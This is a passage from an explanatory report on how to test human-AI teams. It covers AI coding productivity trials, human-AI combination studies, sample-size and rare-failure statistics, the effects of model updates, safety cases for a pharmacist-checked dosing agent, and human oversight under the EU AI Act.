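That caution was justified. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, every later study of a broader population found a smaller gain, and a field experiment in three organisations found one about half as large. A laboratory experiment also found a smaller gain. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a complex task like those at the company and estimated that AI cut the time they took by about 21 per cent, with a wide confidence interval. The more realistic task may explain much of the difference, although the engineers and the AI were different too.

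*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial on real work by METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do. The 16 participants were programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks they wanted to do for these projects, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. They described every task before the toss, so access to AI could not affect how they defined it.

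The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39). The programmers had forecast that AI would save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent. Outside experts were further off, as economists predicted a saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, participants underestimated the gain, putting it at 35 per cent when the measured gain was larger. People's estimates can therefore be too high or too low, which is a problem for field studies that rely on questionnaires because they cannot time the work.

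Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was often wrong (programmers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions), and it lacked knowledge that the programmers had never written down. With only 16 programmers, the trial could not establish how much each factor contributed. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might still speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better systems might help even these experts.

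### When people will not work without the agent

METR (2026) tried to find out whether newer AI systems speed programmers up. From August 2025 it ran a similar trial with 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the earlier trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time returning programmers took by an estimated 18 per cent (confidence interval from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more). For newcomers the estimated reduction was 4 per cent (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR thinks AI probably did speed programmers up by then, but considers its estimates unreliable.

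The main reason is that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them unaided. One avoided anything that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusal more common.

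A hypothetical example shows how this distorts the result. A programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't affect the rest, which cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, or by 25 per cent. If she withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial includes only six tasks, and AI cuts their total from 12 hours to 11. The estimated saving is then 8 per cent, even though the coin tosses are fair.

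Other problems appeared during the trial. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if the toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the hardest tasks, the measured times without AI will be too short. Programmers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

METR is considering several other designs, each with a drawback. Assigning AI to whole programmers rather than tasks would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more people might refuse to join. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would also solve that problem, but would make the study more like a laboratory exercise. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to comply, but would provide less evidence of how habits change. Trials with nurses or pilots who have come to depend on an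 agent could run into the same trouble. An organisation that wants a fair comparison should therefore randomise early, as the researchers did in the Swedish breast-screening trial, before its staff see working without the agent as a punishment.

### A whole firm over 28 months

Researchers can avoid recruiting participants by using records of everyone's work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague usually reviews before they take effect.

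The average programmer's monthly total rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of this increase, so He and colleagues compared the change in each programmer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. For example, if a new user goes from 20 pull requests to 30 (1.5 times as many) while those coworkers go from 20 to 22 (1.1 times as many), the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5/1.1, or about 1.36.

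This method gave a main estimate of 1.46 for April 2026. Output rose by only about 12 per cent when a programmer started using AI and then kept rising with use, so a trial lasting a few days could have missed most of the gain. But programmers chose when to start and how much to use AI, and the most productive may have used it more because they had more to do. The size of the effect also depends on the statistical method. Two methods that compare new users only with people who had not yet started gave average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

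The count of pull requests also did not show a change in how the team worked. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring, but this measure does not include faults that nobody has noticed yet. An exercise with one programmer and one AI could not have revealed the problem, because it includes no colleague whose workload could double.

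### Why the programming results differ

| Study | Work | AI | Measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Short set exercise | Copilot, 2022 | Time to pass the tests | 55.8% less time |
| Paradis and colleagues | Complex set exercise | Google's own tools, 2024 | Time on the task | About 21% less time |
| Becker and colleagues | Own tasks in large, familiar projects | Mainly Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | Time on tasks listed beforehand | 19% more time |
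| METR | Own tasks in more varied projects | Newer tools, from August 2025 | Time on tasks listed beforehand | 18% less for returning programmers, 4% less for new ones; unreliable |
| He and colleagues | Everyday work at one firm | Cursor and Claude Code, 2025–26 | Pull requests per month | 1.46 times as many |

It is tempting to read down the table and conclude that the laboratory exaggerated. But nearly everything else changed along with the setting.

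The type of task clearly matters. The best evidence comes from inside the single firm, where the people, tools and measure of output were the same. Starting to use AI raised output by 44 per cent in codebases created since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the second figure could be due to chance. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, the difference is consistent with both the large gain on a new web server and the slowdown in projects with over a million lines of code.

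Expertise is a less convincing explanation if it means years in the profession. Peng and colleagues found signs that less experienced programmers gained more, but He and colleagues found similar gains for engineers at all levels from junior to senior. Knowledge of the particular code may matter more, since the experts in METR's first trial lost more time on the tasks they knew best. AI could then slow a person down on familiar code and still help the same person with a colleague's project.

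The AI also improved. The ten programmers who took part in both of METR's trials, for whom the estimate went from a loss to a gain, come closest to a test of this. However, selection and the pay cut affected the second trial, and its interval is wide. He and colleagues tried to separate the effects of three new models from the effect of growing use but could not. Their analysis showed as large a jump for a made-up model release in August 2025 as for the real ones.

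Finally, the studies measured different things. In METR's first trial, programmers with AI wrote 47 per cent more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. Their tasks took 19 per cent longer, but a researcher who counted lines would have reported a large benefit. Measures of output and time also need converting before they can be compared. If working hours stay the same, completing 1.46 times as many pull requests means spending about 32 per cent less time on each, whereas a 55.8 per cent saving in time would allow 2.26 times as many.

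No study here changed only the setting. To do that, researchers could have the same programmers do both a set exercise and their own tasks with the same AI, randomly choosing whether they may use it for each piece of work. Until someone runs such a study, these results are good evidence that a measurement from one task poorly predicts the result on another, but much weaker evidence that the laboratory setting itself makes results misleading.

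### What experiments on combinations leave out

The largest body of evidence on a wider range of work comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and includes only those that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

Humans and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The statistic g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so the combination fell short of the better partner by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Which comparison matters depends on the options an organisation has. If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, the AI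 cannot be used alone, so the comparison with people alone is the relevant one.

On average, the combination beat both people and the AI when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

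The kind of task also mattered. Combinations showed a loss when the task was to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and a gain when it was to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The estimated gain is based on only 34 results and is compatible with no gain, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference, although researchers have studied both extensively.

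These results provide little direct evidence about the field. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangements researchers chose to study may not be typical of practice. Their entry rule also excludes work that neither the human nor the machine can do alone, such as the drone crews' missions, and so leaves out the most interdependent teams. It would also exclude the Swedish trial, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone. Few hospitals would allow such a group, so the rule, though sensible in a laboratory, excludes most field trials in medicine.

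The laboratory pattern can still guide a field test, provided researchers measure how well the person and the AI each perform where they will work. An AI that outperforms nurses on clear photographs may do worse than they do on the dark photographs a busy clinic produces. The nurses and the AI together might then do better than either alone, even if adding a person worsened performance in the laboratory.

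### Direction, size and the ranking of designs

The size of an effect is the laboratory finding least likely to hold in the field. Mitchell found large differences between paired laboratory and field effects even where the correlation was high, and estimates of AI's benefit to programmers changed several times in four years. A percentage from a testbed is therefore not a sound basis for a hospital's budget.

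The direction of a laboratory effect is safer to generalize to the field than its size, particularly when the effect is large and has appeared with several tasks and agents. The consistent benefit of training is therefore more likely to hold in the field than the advantage of all-human teams, which newer agents may have reduced. Small effects deserve little confidence, since almost a quarter of those in Mitchell's data reversed direction in the field.

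A laboratory ranking of two designs is often more likely to hold in the field than either design's score. If students try harder than staff would, both designs benefit, and the difference between them may remain. Mitchell's correlations support this only indirectly, because they compare effects from different research topics rather than rival versions of one agent. A ranking can also reverse if field conditions harm one design more than the other. Suppose design A scores 80 in the laboratory and design B scores 70. If both lose 10 points in real work, A is still ahead. But if A needs a fast connection and loses 25 points without one, B wins by 60 to 55. The system used in the Thai clinics also depended on a fast connection.

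Laboratory results are most useful for deciding which designs deserve a field test and what might go wrong in one, but they are a risky basis for deciding how large the test should be. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so if an effect is half as large in the field as in the laboratory, researchers need four times as many people to detect it. For an effect of 0.64 standard deviations, a comparison of two groups needs about 40 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. For an effect of 0.32, it needs more than 150 in each group, and few organisations can spare that many pilots or surgeons.

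## Why real-world and long-term testing is hard

Apart from the shortage of pilots and surgeons, studying teams in the real world can take a lot of time and money. Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, explain, without giving figures, that researchers commonly use simulated or controlled environments for this reason. Real-world studies take longer and cost more partly because dangerous failures are rare, teams are hard to recruit and keep together, and the agent may change before the study ends.

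Long field studies of teams are possible. The National Academies cite research on military teams going back to the 1950s, as well as studies of nuclear submarine crews and Antarctic expeditions. But they find that most research on teamwork has examined teams that stay together for hours, not days or weeks. People on a team learn, tire and quarrel over time, and a machine member adds a new difficulty because it can be replaced overnight with a version that makes different mistakes.

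### Rare failures need many trials

Suppose that an agent fails dangerously with probability p on each mission, independently of the others. The chance of n missions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n missions without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

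p ≈ 3/n

To support a claim that an agent fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 missions, researchers need about 30,000 missions without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one mission fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

The Arizona drone missions lasted 40 minutes each. At that length, 30,000 missions would take 20,000 hours, and ten crews each flying five missions a day would need 600 working days. Even if none of the X-62A's 21 test flights included a dangerous failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 13 per cent.

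The formula also relies on generous assumptions. Missions that one crew flies on the same day in the same weather are not fully independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent missions would. The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test, and an agent with a perfect record in daylight may fail often in fog. Someone also has to notice each failure, because an error that both the person and the agent miss will count as a success. If the developer replaces the agent after 20,000 missions, the cautious course is to restart the count.

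### A team of three counts once

Each team gets one mission score, so a study of 60 people in teams of three has only 20 data points. Comparing two versions of an agent leaves 10 teams for each. Such a study would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which most psychologists would consider a medium effect.

A study comparing two groups needs about 16/d² teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent significance level. When d is 0.5, that is 64 teams in each group, or 384 people in total with three people per team.

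Outcomes that researchers measure separately for each person, such as trust, lose less information than outcomes measured once per team. If ρ is the correlation between teammates' scores, N people in teams of m provide about as much information as N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, the 60 participants in teams of three provide about as much information as 30 independent people.

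Dropout makes the problem much worse when a study has several sessions. Suppose there are four sessions and each person has a 10 per cent chance of leaving before each of the last three. A person working alone has a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of finishing. A team of three finishes intact only if all its members return every time, and the chance of that is 39 per cent (0.9⁹). About eight of the original 20 teams would remain.

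| To detect a difference of half a standard deviation | People working alone | Teams of three |
|---|---|---|
| Data points needed | 128 | 128 |
| People needed for one session | 128 | 384 |
| People to recruit for four sessions | 176 | 993 |

The teams that remain may also be the ones that liked the agent. Researchers can replace a missing member, but that makes it a different team. In hospitals and airlines, where crews change from shift to shift, replacing members may be more realistic than keeping the same three people together. Researchers then have to account for who worked with whom, and one unusual nurse can affect the results of several teams.

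### Updates that make a team worse

If a study runs long enough to show how habits change, the developer may update the agent before it ends. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how an update affects people who are used to the old version. They hired online workers to play a game on the CAJA platform, in which players separate defective boxes from sound ones. An AI called Marvin gave advice on each box. Players who accepted the advice gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing.

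The true answers were random, so nobody could become good at judging boxes. Players could learn only which kinds of boxes Marvin got wrong, such as those that were both blue and square. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first, and a player who accepted all of its answers at that rate could expect to earn nothing.

After 75 of the 150 boxes, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. One group of players got a version that made no new kinds of mistake. It might now be wrong only about small blue squares, for instance. These players did better than they would have without an update. Another group got a version that made mistakes on boxes the old one had judged correctly. They did worse than they would have without an update, because they had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

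An invented example shows how an update that makes Marvin more accurate can harm a player who has learned when to trust the old version. Out of 100 boxes, Marvin is wrong about 20 blue squares, and the experienced player accepts its advice only on the other 80, earning $3.20. After the update Marvin makes only 15 mistakes, but ten of them are among the boxes on which she trusts it. If she keeps to her old rule, she gains 4 cents each on 70 boxes and loses 16 cents each on ten, which leaves her with $1.20. A player who always accepted the advice would go from earning nothing to earning $1.00.

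Bansal and colleagues also measured how often updates to real classifiers introduce new errors. They trained each classifier on 200 examples, trained a new version on 5,000, and calculated the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also got right. Across six comparisons, involving reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, this share ranged from 40 to 76 per cent, although every new version performed better overall. Updates to a mature product might change less, since few developers would release a classifier trained on only 200 examples. Developers can also penalise new errors during training, which Bansal and colleagues found could often prevent some of them without much loss of accuracy.

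The result from the game also comes from a laboratory, and the players had no expertise to fall back on. A radiologist can sometimes see that advice is wrong, which would reduce the effect. But people may also take a long time to adjust. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that users in controlled simulations reacted too weakly to both an AI's successes and its failures, so they were slow to learn how accurate it was. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting an AI after an update had made it worse.

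In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) calls part of the problem "update opacity": users can't tell how or why an update has changed the system's behaviour. He points out that a team's performance eventually recovers, but that patients could be at risk in the meantime. Researchers who measure performance a month after an update may therefore be measuring a team that is still relearning the system.

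Updates already complicate field studies of AI. For example, He and colleagues had to contend with three new models during the 28-month period they studied at a software firm. At that pace, a year-long study would probably include at least one new model. Researchers can ask the developer to freeze the agent, but their results may then describe a version that nobody uses any more, and freezing it could mean withholding a safety fix. If they let the agent change, they have less evidence about each version.

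The National Academies recommend testing with users before every software update, particularly one that changes what the system displays or how it behaves. The US military usually tests a system during development and again once it is mature, a sequence the Academies consider unsuitable for AI that changes throughout its life. They also want testbeds that can repeat tests after deployment whenever there is a meaningful change, although they admit that someone still has to define "meaningful". The advice is sensible, but professional crews would quickly run out if they had to test every update. A developer could first run the old and new versions on the same recorded cases, which needs no participants, and reserve the crews for updates that introduce many new errors.

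### Obstacles that researchers have documented

Researchers also give reasons other than cost for staying in the laboratory. Bansal and colleagues write that they would ideally have tested people in real settings, but that they would have had less control over the AI's performance, and differences in the experts' experience might have hidden the effect they were looking for.

Researchers also cannot schedule some of the situations they want to study, such as a battle or a building collapse. The National Academies note that complex military tasks often cannot be performed under realistic conditions even in training. Expert participants are expensive, too. METR's first trial with programmers covered 246 tasks of about two hours each, which at $150 an hour comes to roughly $74,000 in pay for only 16 people.

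Control groups are often missing. The F-16 study had no squadrons that went without the training, and the Polish study had no clinics that went without AI. People who have come to depend on an agent may also refuse to work without it, as METR found.

Many agents have also been too immature for real work. The synthetic drone pilot stopped interacting with its crew in four of 50 missions, which would have ruled out a trial with a real aircraft. In 2022 the National Academies judged that AI systems still fell well short of what an effective teammate needs. Immaturity is now less of an obstacle in software firms, where agents do everyday work, but an agent that writes usable code may still be far from ready for a cockpit.

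Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn in defence, but developers in every field have weak incentives to test their systems in real-world conditions. The National Academies, citing Beede and colleagues, observe that evaluating AI systems in real-world contexts is neither required nor customary. They also mention developers who raise expectations to win research funding or sell a product. A developer who has promised a lot has little reason to pay for a field test that might show that the system falls short.

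Verhagen and colleagues write that researchers also have not agreed on what a good study requires. For example, of two studies on what affects people's trust in an agent, one used a shooting game and the other a two-dimensional rescue task, so their results are hard to compare. Verhagen and colleagues propose guidelines, a library of reusable team designs, testbeds with interchangeable parts and a standard template for describing studies.

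These would make laboratory studies easier to compare and could free some of the effort that now goes into building new testbeds. They would do less for long field studies. The suggested template has fields for the team's roles, the task and the measures, but none for how long people worked with the agent. Adding one would take little effort and would make existing long studies much easier to find.

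### Obstacles that are plausible but less well documented

The need for ethical approval probably prevents some of the most informative tests. A committee could reasonably refuse to let researchers plant errors in an agent that advises on real patients, even though this is the quickest way to learn whether doctors catch errors. Consent can also be harder to obtain from teams than from individuals. If each member of a five-person team independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to take part, all five will agree in only 59 per cent of teams. But consent is not always a problem, since very few women declined to join the Swedish screening trial.

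Liability may change what a trial measures. If a patient is harmed, the hospital, the developer and the doctor may blame one another. A cautious hospital would therefore have someone check everything the agent does, and the trial would provide little evidence about how the team performs after the checks end.

Workers may also object to monitoring. Researchers increasingly measure teamwork from communication records, usually of who contacts whom and when. This suits long studies because it doesn't interrupt anyone, but a manager could use the same records to find out who was slow to reply to a warning. Staff who suspect this may start having awkward conversations in person instead, and the records will then miss some of the coordination researchers wanted to study.

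Academic careers probably favour short studies as well. A doctoral student with four years can run several laboratory experiments, but could easily spend the first two years of a field study on approvals and recruitment. The Swedish trial took almost five years to produce its main result. Studies that nobody starts leave no record, so the number of long studies these pressures prevent is hard to know.

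### Designs that get part of the way

An organisation can run an agent silently beside normal work. The agent receives the same information as the staff and records what it would have done, but nobody sees its output. This removes most of the risk to patients or passengers, and therefore many of the problems over ethics and liability. It also lets researchers test an immature agent on thousands of real cases, which helps them find rare failures. In Thailand, a silent run in the clinics could have shown how many photographs the system would reject and how long each upload took.

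Silent running can't test the team. It doesn't show whether nurses would trust the grades or what they would do about a queue. It also works poorly when the agent's actions would have changed what happened next. If a silent agent would have turned a drone left but the human pilot turned it right, the rest of the mission provides little evidence about the agent.

Staggered introduction provides a control group. Every hospital eventually gets the agent, but in random order, so researchers can compare hospitals that have it with those still waiting. They can measure how much results change in the two groups over the same months, much as He and colleagues did with programmers. Staff may find a staggered start fairer than a trial in which some never get the agent.

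If only two hospitals take part, though, a new head of department at one of them could explain the whole difference in results. Each hospital counts as roughly one data point, as each team does, so the sample is small. Updates also cause trouble, because a hospital that starts a year late may receive a newer version of the system. Hatherley warns that copies of one system can become different if each learns from local data. A doctor who works at two hospitals could then get different diagnoses for two identical patients. The developer would need to give every site the same version at the same time.

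Live exercises linked to simulators let researchers stage rare emergencies when they need them. A crew flies a real aircraft through real weather while computers simulate the enemy, much as the X-62A team did in 2022. The National Academies argue that a testbed without real-world uncertainty lacks a critical element of research on these teams, and suggest that "living labs" in disaster management could stand in for complex military operations. Such exercises expose the agent to bad radio links and incomplete information without endangering the people it is supposed to rescue. But they are expensive, which limits the number of runs and teams, and participants know that something is about to go wrong.

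Repeated simulator sessions with professionals are better suited to studying change. Airline pilots already return to simulators for regular training, so researchers could add an agent to those sessions. They could keep the software fixed, stage the same failure for every crew and measure each crew's performance before, during and after it. They could run several uneventful sessions first, so that the failure comes when crews have begun to relax. This design avoids relying on students and single sessions, and it requires fewer extra hours from experts. However, the number of teams would still be small, crews would face no real consequences, and researchers could not see what workarounds crews invent between sessions.

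Researchers can combine these designs to reduce the number of trials. Suppose the agent makes no dangerous errors in 300 missions of silent running. By the rule of three, it makes such an error on at most about 1 mission in 100. Suppose also that crews in a simulator catch all 300 staged errors, so they miss at most about 1 in 100. Multiplying the two bounds gives a harm rate of at most about 1 in 10,000 missions, from 600 trials instead of 30,000, though with somewhat less than 95 per cent confidence.

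The saving holds only if the staged errors are as hard to spot as real ones and crews are no more alert in the simulator than at work. If tired crews with other duties missed one error in ten, the bound would rise to 1 in 1,000.

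## What the gap means for assuring teams in high-risk settings

A hospital or an airline has to justify its assumptions about how people will work with an agent before anyone's life depends on those assumptions. The goal is assurance, an engineering term for confidence, justified by argument and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often write out their reasoning in a safety case so that others can look for weak points.

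### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim that something is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The evidence consists of test results, incident records and calculations. The argument sets out why the evidence supports the claim, usually by dividing it into smaller, testable claims.

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to read patients' records and propose drug doses, which a pharmacist then approves or changes. The hospital's main claim might be that no more than 1 in 100 doses leaving the pharmacy for the general wards is wrong. It could support this by claiming that the agent proposes the right dose in 95 per cent of cases and that the pharmacists are qualified to recognise a wrong dose.

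The main claim could be false even if both supporting claims are true. A pharmacist who can recognise a wrong dose may not look closely at the 300th proposal of the day. She may assume the agent has considered an allergy when nobody gave it that part of the record. Her correction may reach the ward after a nurse has given the drug. Testing either member alone would miss these problems, so the safety case also needs claims about who checks what, how often checks succeed, whether corrections arrive in time, and what happens when the agent stops working.

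Regulators tend to oversee a team's human and machine members separately. In Hughes and Habli's example, one body licenses a clinician and another approves the AI medical device the clinician works with, but it is unclear how anyone should oversee the two as a team. Hughes and Habli add that blame is harder to assign when the team is not clearly defined. There may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for a harm, or so many people may have contributed to it that no one is held responsible.

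### How 0.5 per cent becomes 2 per cent

Suppose the agent proposes a wrong dose in 5 per cent of cases, and a simulator study finds that pharmacists catch 90 per cent of these errors. If e is the agent's error rate and c is the share of errors that people catch, the share of all doses that are wrong and get through is:

e(1 − c) = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%

In 10,000 cases the agent makes 500 errors, the pharmacists catch 450, and 50 get through. That is half the hospital's limit.

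If, after months of use, the pharmacists catch only 60 per cent of the errors, 0.05 × 0.40, or 2 per cent, of all doses will be wrong and get through. That is 200 wrong doses in 10,000, four times as many as before and twice the limit. The agent has not changed, and anyone who tested it alone would still find it right 95 per cent of the time. The team exceeds the limit if the pharmacists catch fewer than 80 per cent of the errors.

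A more accurate agent might not solve the problem. If an update halves the agent's error rate to 2.5 per cent, but pharmacists who now rarely see an error catch only 60 per cent of them, 1 per cent of doses will be wrong. That is twice the rate the simulator study predicted.

The calculation also assumes that pharmacists never turn a correct proposal into a wrong dose. If they do so in a share f of the cases the agent got right, the total becomes e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f. With c back at 90 per cent and f at 1 per cent, the total is 0.5 + 0.95, or 1.45 per cent. The team would exceed its limit mainly because of errors the pharmacists introduced, and these would go uncounted in a simulator study that tracked only the agent's errors.

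The 0.5 per cent figure therefore rests on several assumptions, and the hospital can test each of them on its own wards.

| Assumption | How it could be wrong | Field measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent errs in 5% of cases | This hospital's patients are sicker, or their records less complete, than those in the test | The agent's error rate in a random sample of the hospital's own cases |
| Pharmacists catch 90% of the errors | In the simulator they expected errors and had no other duties | Share of the agent's errors that they correct on ordinary shifts |
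| They go on catching 90% | Months of correct proposals make them less careful | The same share, measured again every few months |
| Corrections arrive in time | A nurse gives the drug first | Times of the proposal, the correction and the dose |
| Pharmacists leave correct proposals alone | They distrust the agent or misread its display | Share of correct proposals that they change to wrong doses |
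| The missed errors are no more dangerous than the others | The hardest errors to spot may also do the most harm | Severity of each missed error |
| The agent stays the same | The developer updates it | Software version for every case, with separate results for each version |

### Measuring the checks

Incident reports can't supply most of these measurements, because they include only errors that somebody noticed. The hospital could instead have a second pharmacist check a random sample of doses after the first has approved them but before they reach the patient, without the first knowing which doses are in the sample. This would measure how well the first pharmacist ordinarily checks, and any error the second spots could be corrected before it harms a patient. The sample should be a small share of each day's work, because a pharmacist who expects a colleague to recheck everything may check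 less carefully.

Among 2,000 sampled doses, the agent would make about 100 errors. If the pharmacists caught 60 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 50 to 70 per cent, which clearly rules out 90 per cent. One hospital could collect that much evidence. But if the agent erred only once in 1,000 doses, finding 100 errors would take 100,000 sampled doses, and for very rare failures the rule of three implies that direct measurement is infeasible.

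A low result could mean that the agent's errors on the wards are harder to spot than those in the simulator, rather than that the pharmacists have become careless. Suppose they catch every obvious error and miss every subtle one. If a tenth of the errors in the simulator were subtle and two fifths of those on the wards are, the pharmacists would catch 90 per cent in the simulator and 60 per cent on the wards from the first day. Reminders to concentrate would then do nothing, but a better display might help. To separate the explanations, the hospital could give pharmacists comparable sets of recorded cases at the start and again after six months. If they caught a smaller share of errors the second time, that would suggest that the pharmacists had changed. A steady share would suggest that the difference lay in the cases, although people who know they are being tested may be more careful than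 usual.

### Which team the evidence describes

A safety case has to state which team it covers. Hughes and Habli argue that defining the scope is essential to safety analysis, and that the term "human-AI team" is too broad to define it. They also treat a description of a team as true only at a particular moment, since the team's members and structure can change. A safety case written for two experienced pharmacists on a day shift may not cover one newly qualified pharmacist at night.

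Teams with the same number of members can also need different safety cases. Three of Hughes and Habli's five main types of team consist of one person and one AI. In the type they call "AI Assistant", both members could do the task alone, as when a person and an AI each classify a photograph. In another type, neither can finish without the other, because each can perform only some of the steps or has information that the other lacks. If the agent fails in the first type, the person can carry on, though deskilling could make the work slower or worse. In the second type, the work stops. The two safety cases therefore need different claims about what happens when the agent fails.

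Two teams should match in task, roles, expertise, stakes, agent version and duration before evidence from one is used to support a claim about the other. Where they differ, the safety case has to explain why the difference does not matter.

The task includes the mix of cases, so a study of adults' doses is weak evidence about children's. Roles include who makes the decision and when each member sees the other's answer. A pharmacist who works out a dose before seeing the agent's proposal has something to compare it with, while one who sees the proposal first may just accept it. Expertise covers both the work and the agent, since a pharmacist with 20 years' experience may have used the agent for only a day. The Norwegian colonoscopy study found that AI helped less experienced doctors but not experienced ones, so differences in expertise can matter even within one profession.

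Stakes affect how carefully people check the machine's work and how willing they are to overrule it. The agent's version matters because an update can introduce errors that users haven't learned to expect. Duration matters because results from the first week can't support a claim about the second year. A reader would learn a lot about the task and the roles from Hughes and Habli's reporting checklist, but it has no question about the stakes or the software version.

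Some differences between a study and the workplace make the study's results conservative. If pharmacists in a study had less time per dose than pharmacists on the wards, and everything else matched, those on the wards would probably do better than the study's results suggest. Most differences are harder to judge, particularly when there are several at once, and the hospital would do better to run a small study of the new arrangement than to argue that the old results apply.

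### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on providers, who develop "high-risk" AI systems or have them developed, and on deployers, who use them. Those duties do not apply yet. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted to postpone them so that the necessary standards and support would be in place first (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

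The European Commission's *Article 14* currently requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

These requirements are sensible, but they concern what an overseer is able to do. Article 14 does not set a share of errors that overseers must catch, or require anyone to measure it. One could argue that showing a system can be "effectively" overseen requires testing people as they oversee it. On a narrower reading, the pharmacy agent's provider could supply a clear display, an override button and a warning about over-reliance, and still comply when the pharmacists caught only 60 per cent of the errors.

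For certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt uses such as policing and border control. A second person helps less if both people tend to miss the same errors. In the pharmacy, if two people each caught 60 per cent of errors independently, errors would get through in 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.8 per cent, of cases. If the second person caught only a fifth of what the first had missed, because the same proposal misled both, the figure would be 1.6 per cent. Only testing the people together could show which figure is closer.

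Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act requires the provider to make overseers aware of automation bias, but the bias arises where the deployer's staff work. A provider can't control how many proposals a pharmacist has to check in an hour. The Act requires deployers to choose competent overseers, but competent people can still rely too much on a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that bias occurred often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. They suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. This would help, but much of that research comes from short laboratory studies, so the standards could have the same gaps.

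In an earlier opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, the European Parliament warned that people who rely on AI can, over the longer term, miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. The Act's final explanatory notes do not include that warning.

Adding an overseer does not exempt a system from the strict rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human oversight is a condition of compliance and does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk. This seems right, since we can't tell from an overseer's presence alone how much risk the overseer removes.

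### Testing and monitoring in real conditions

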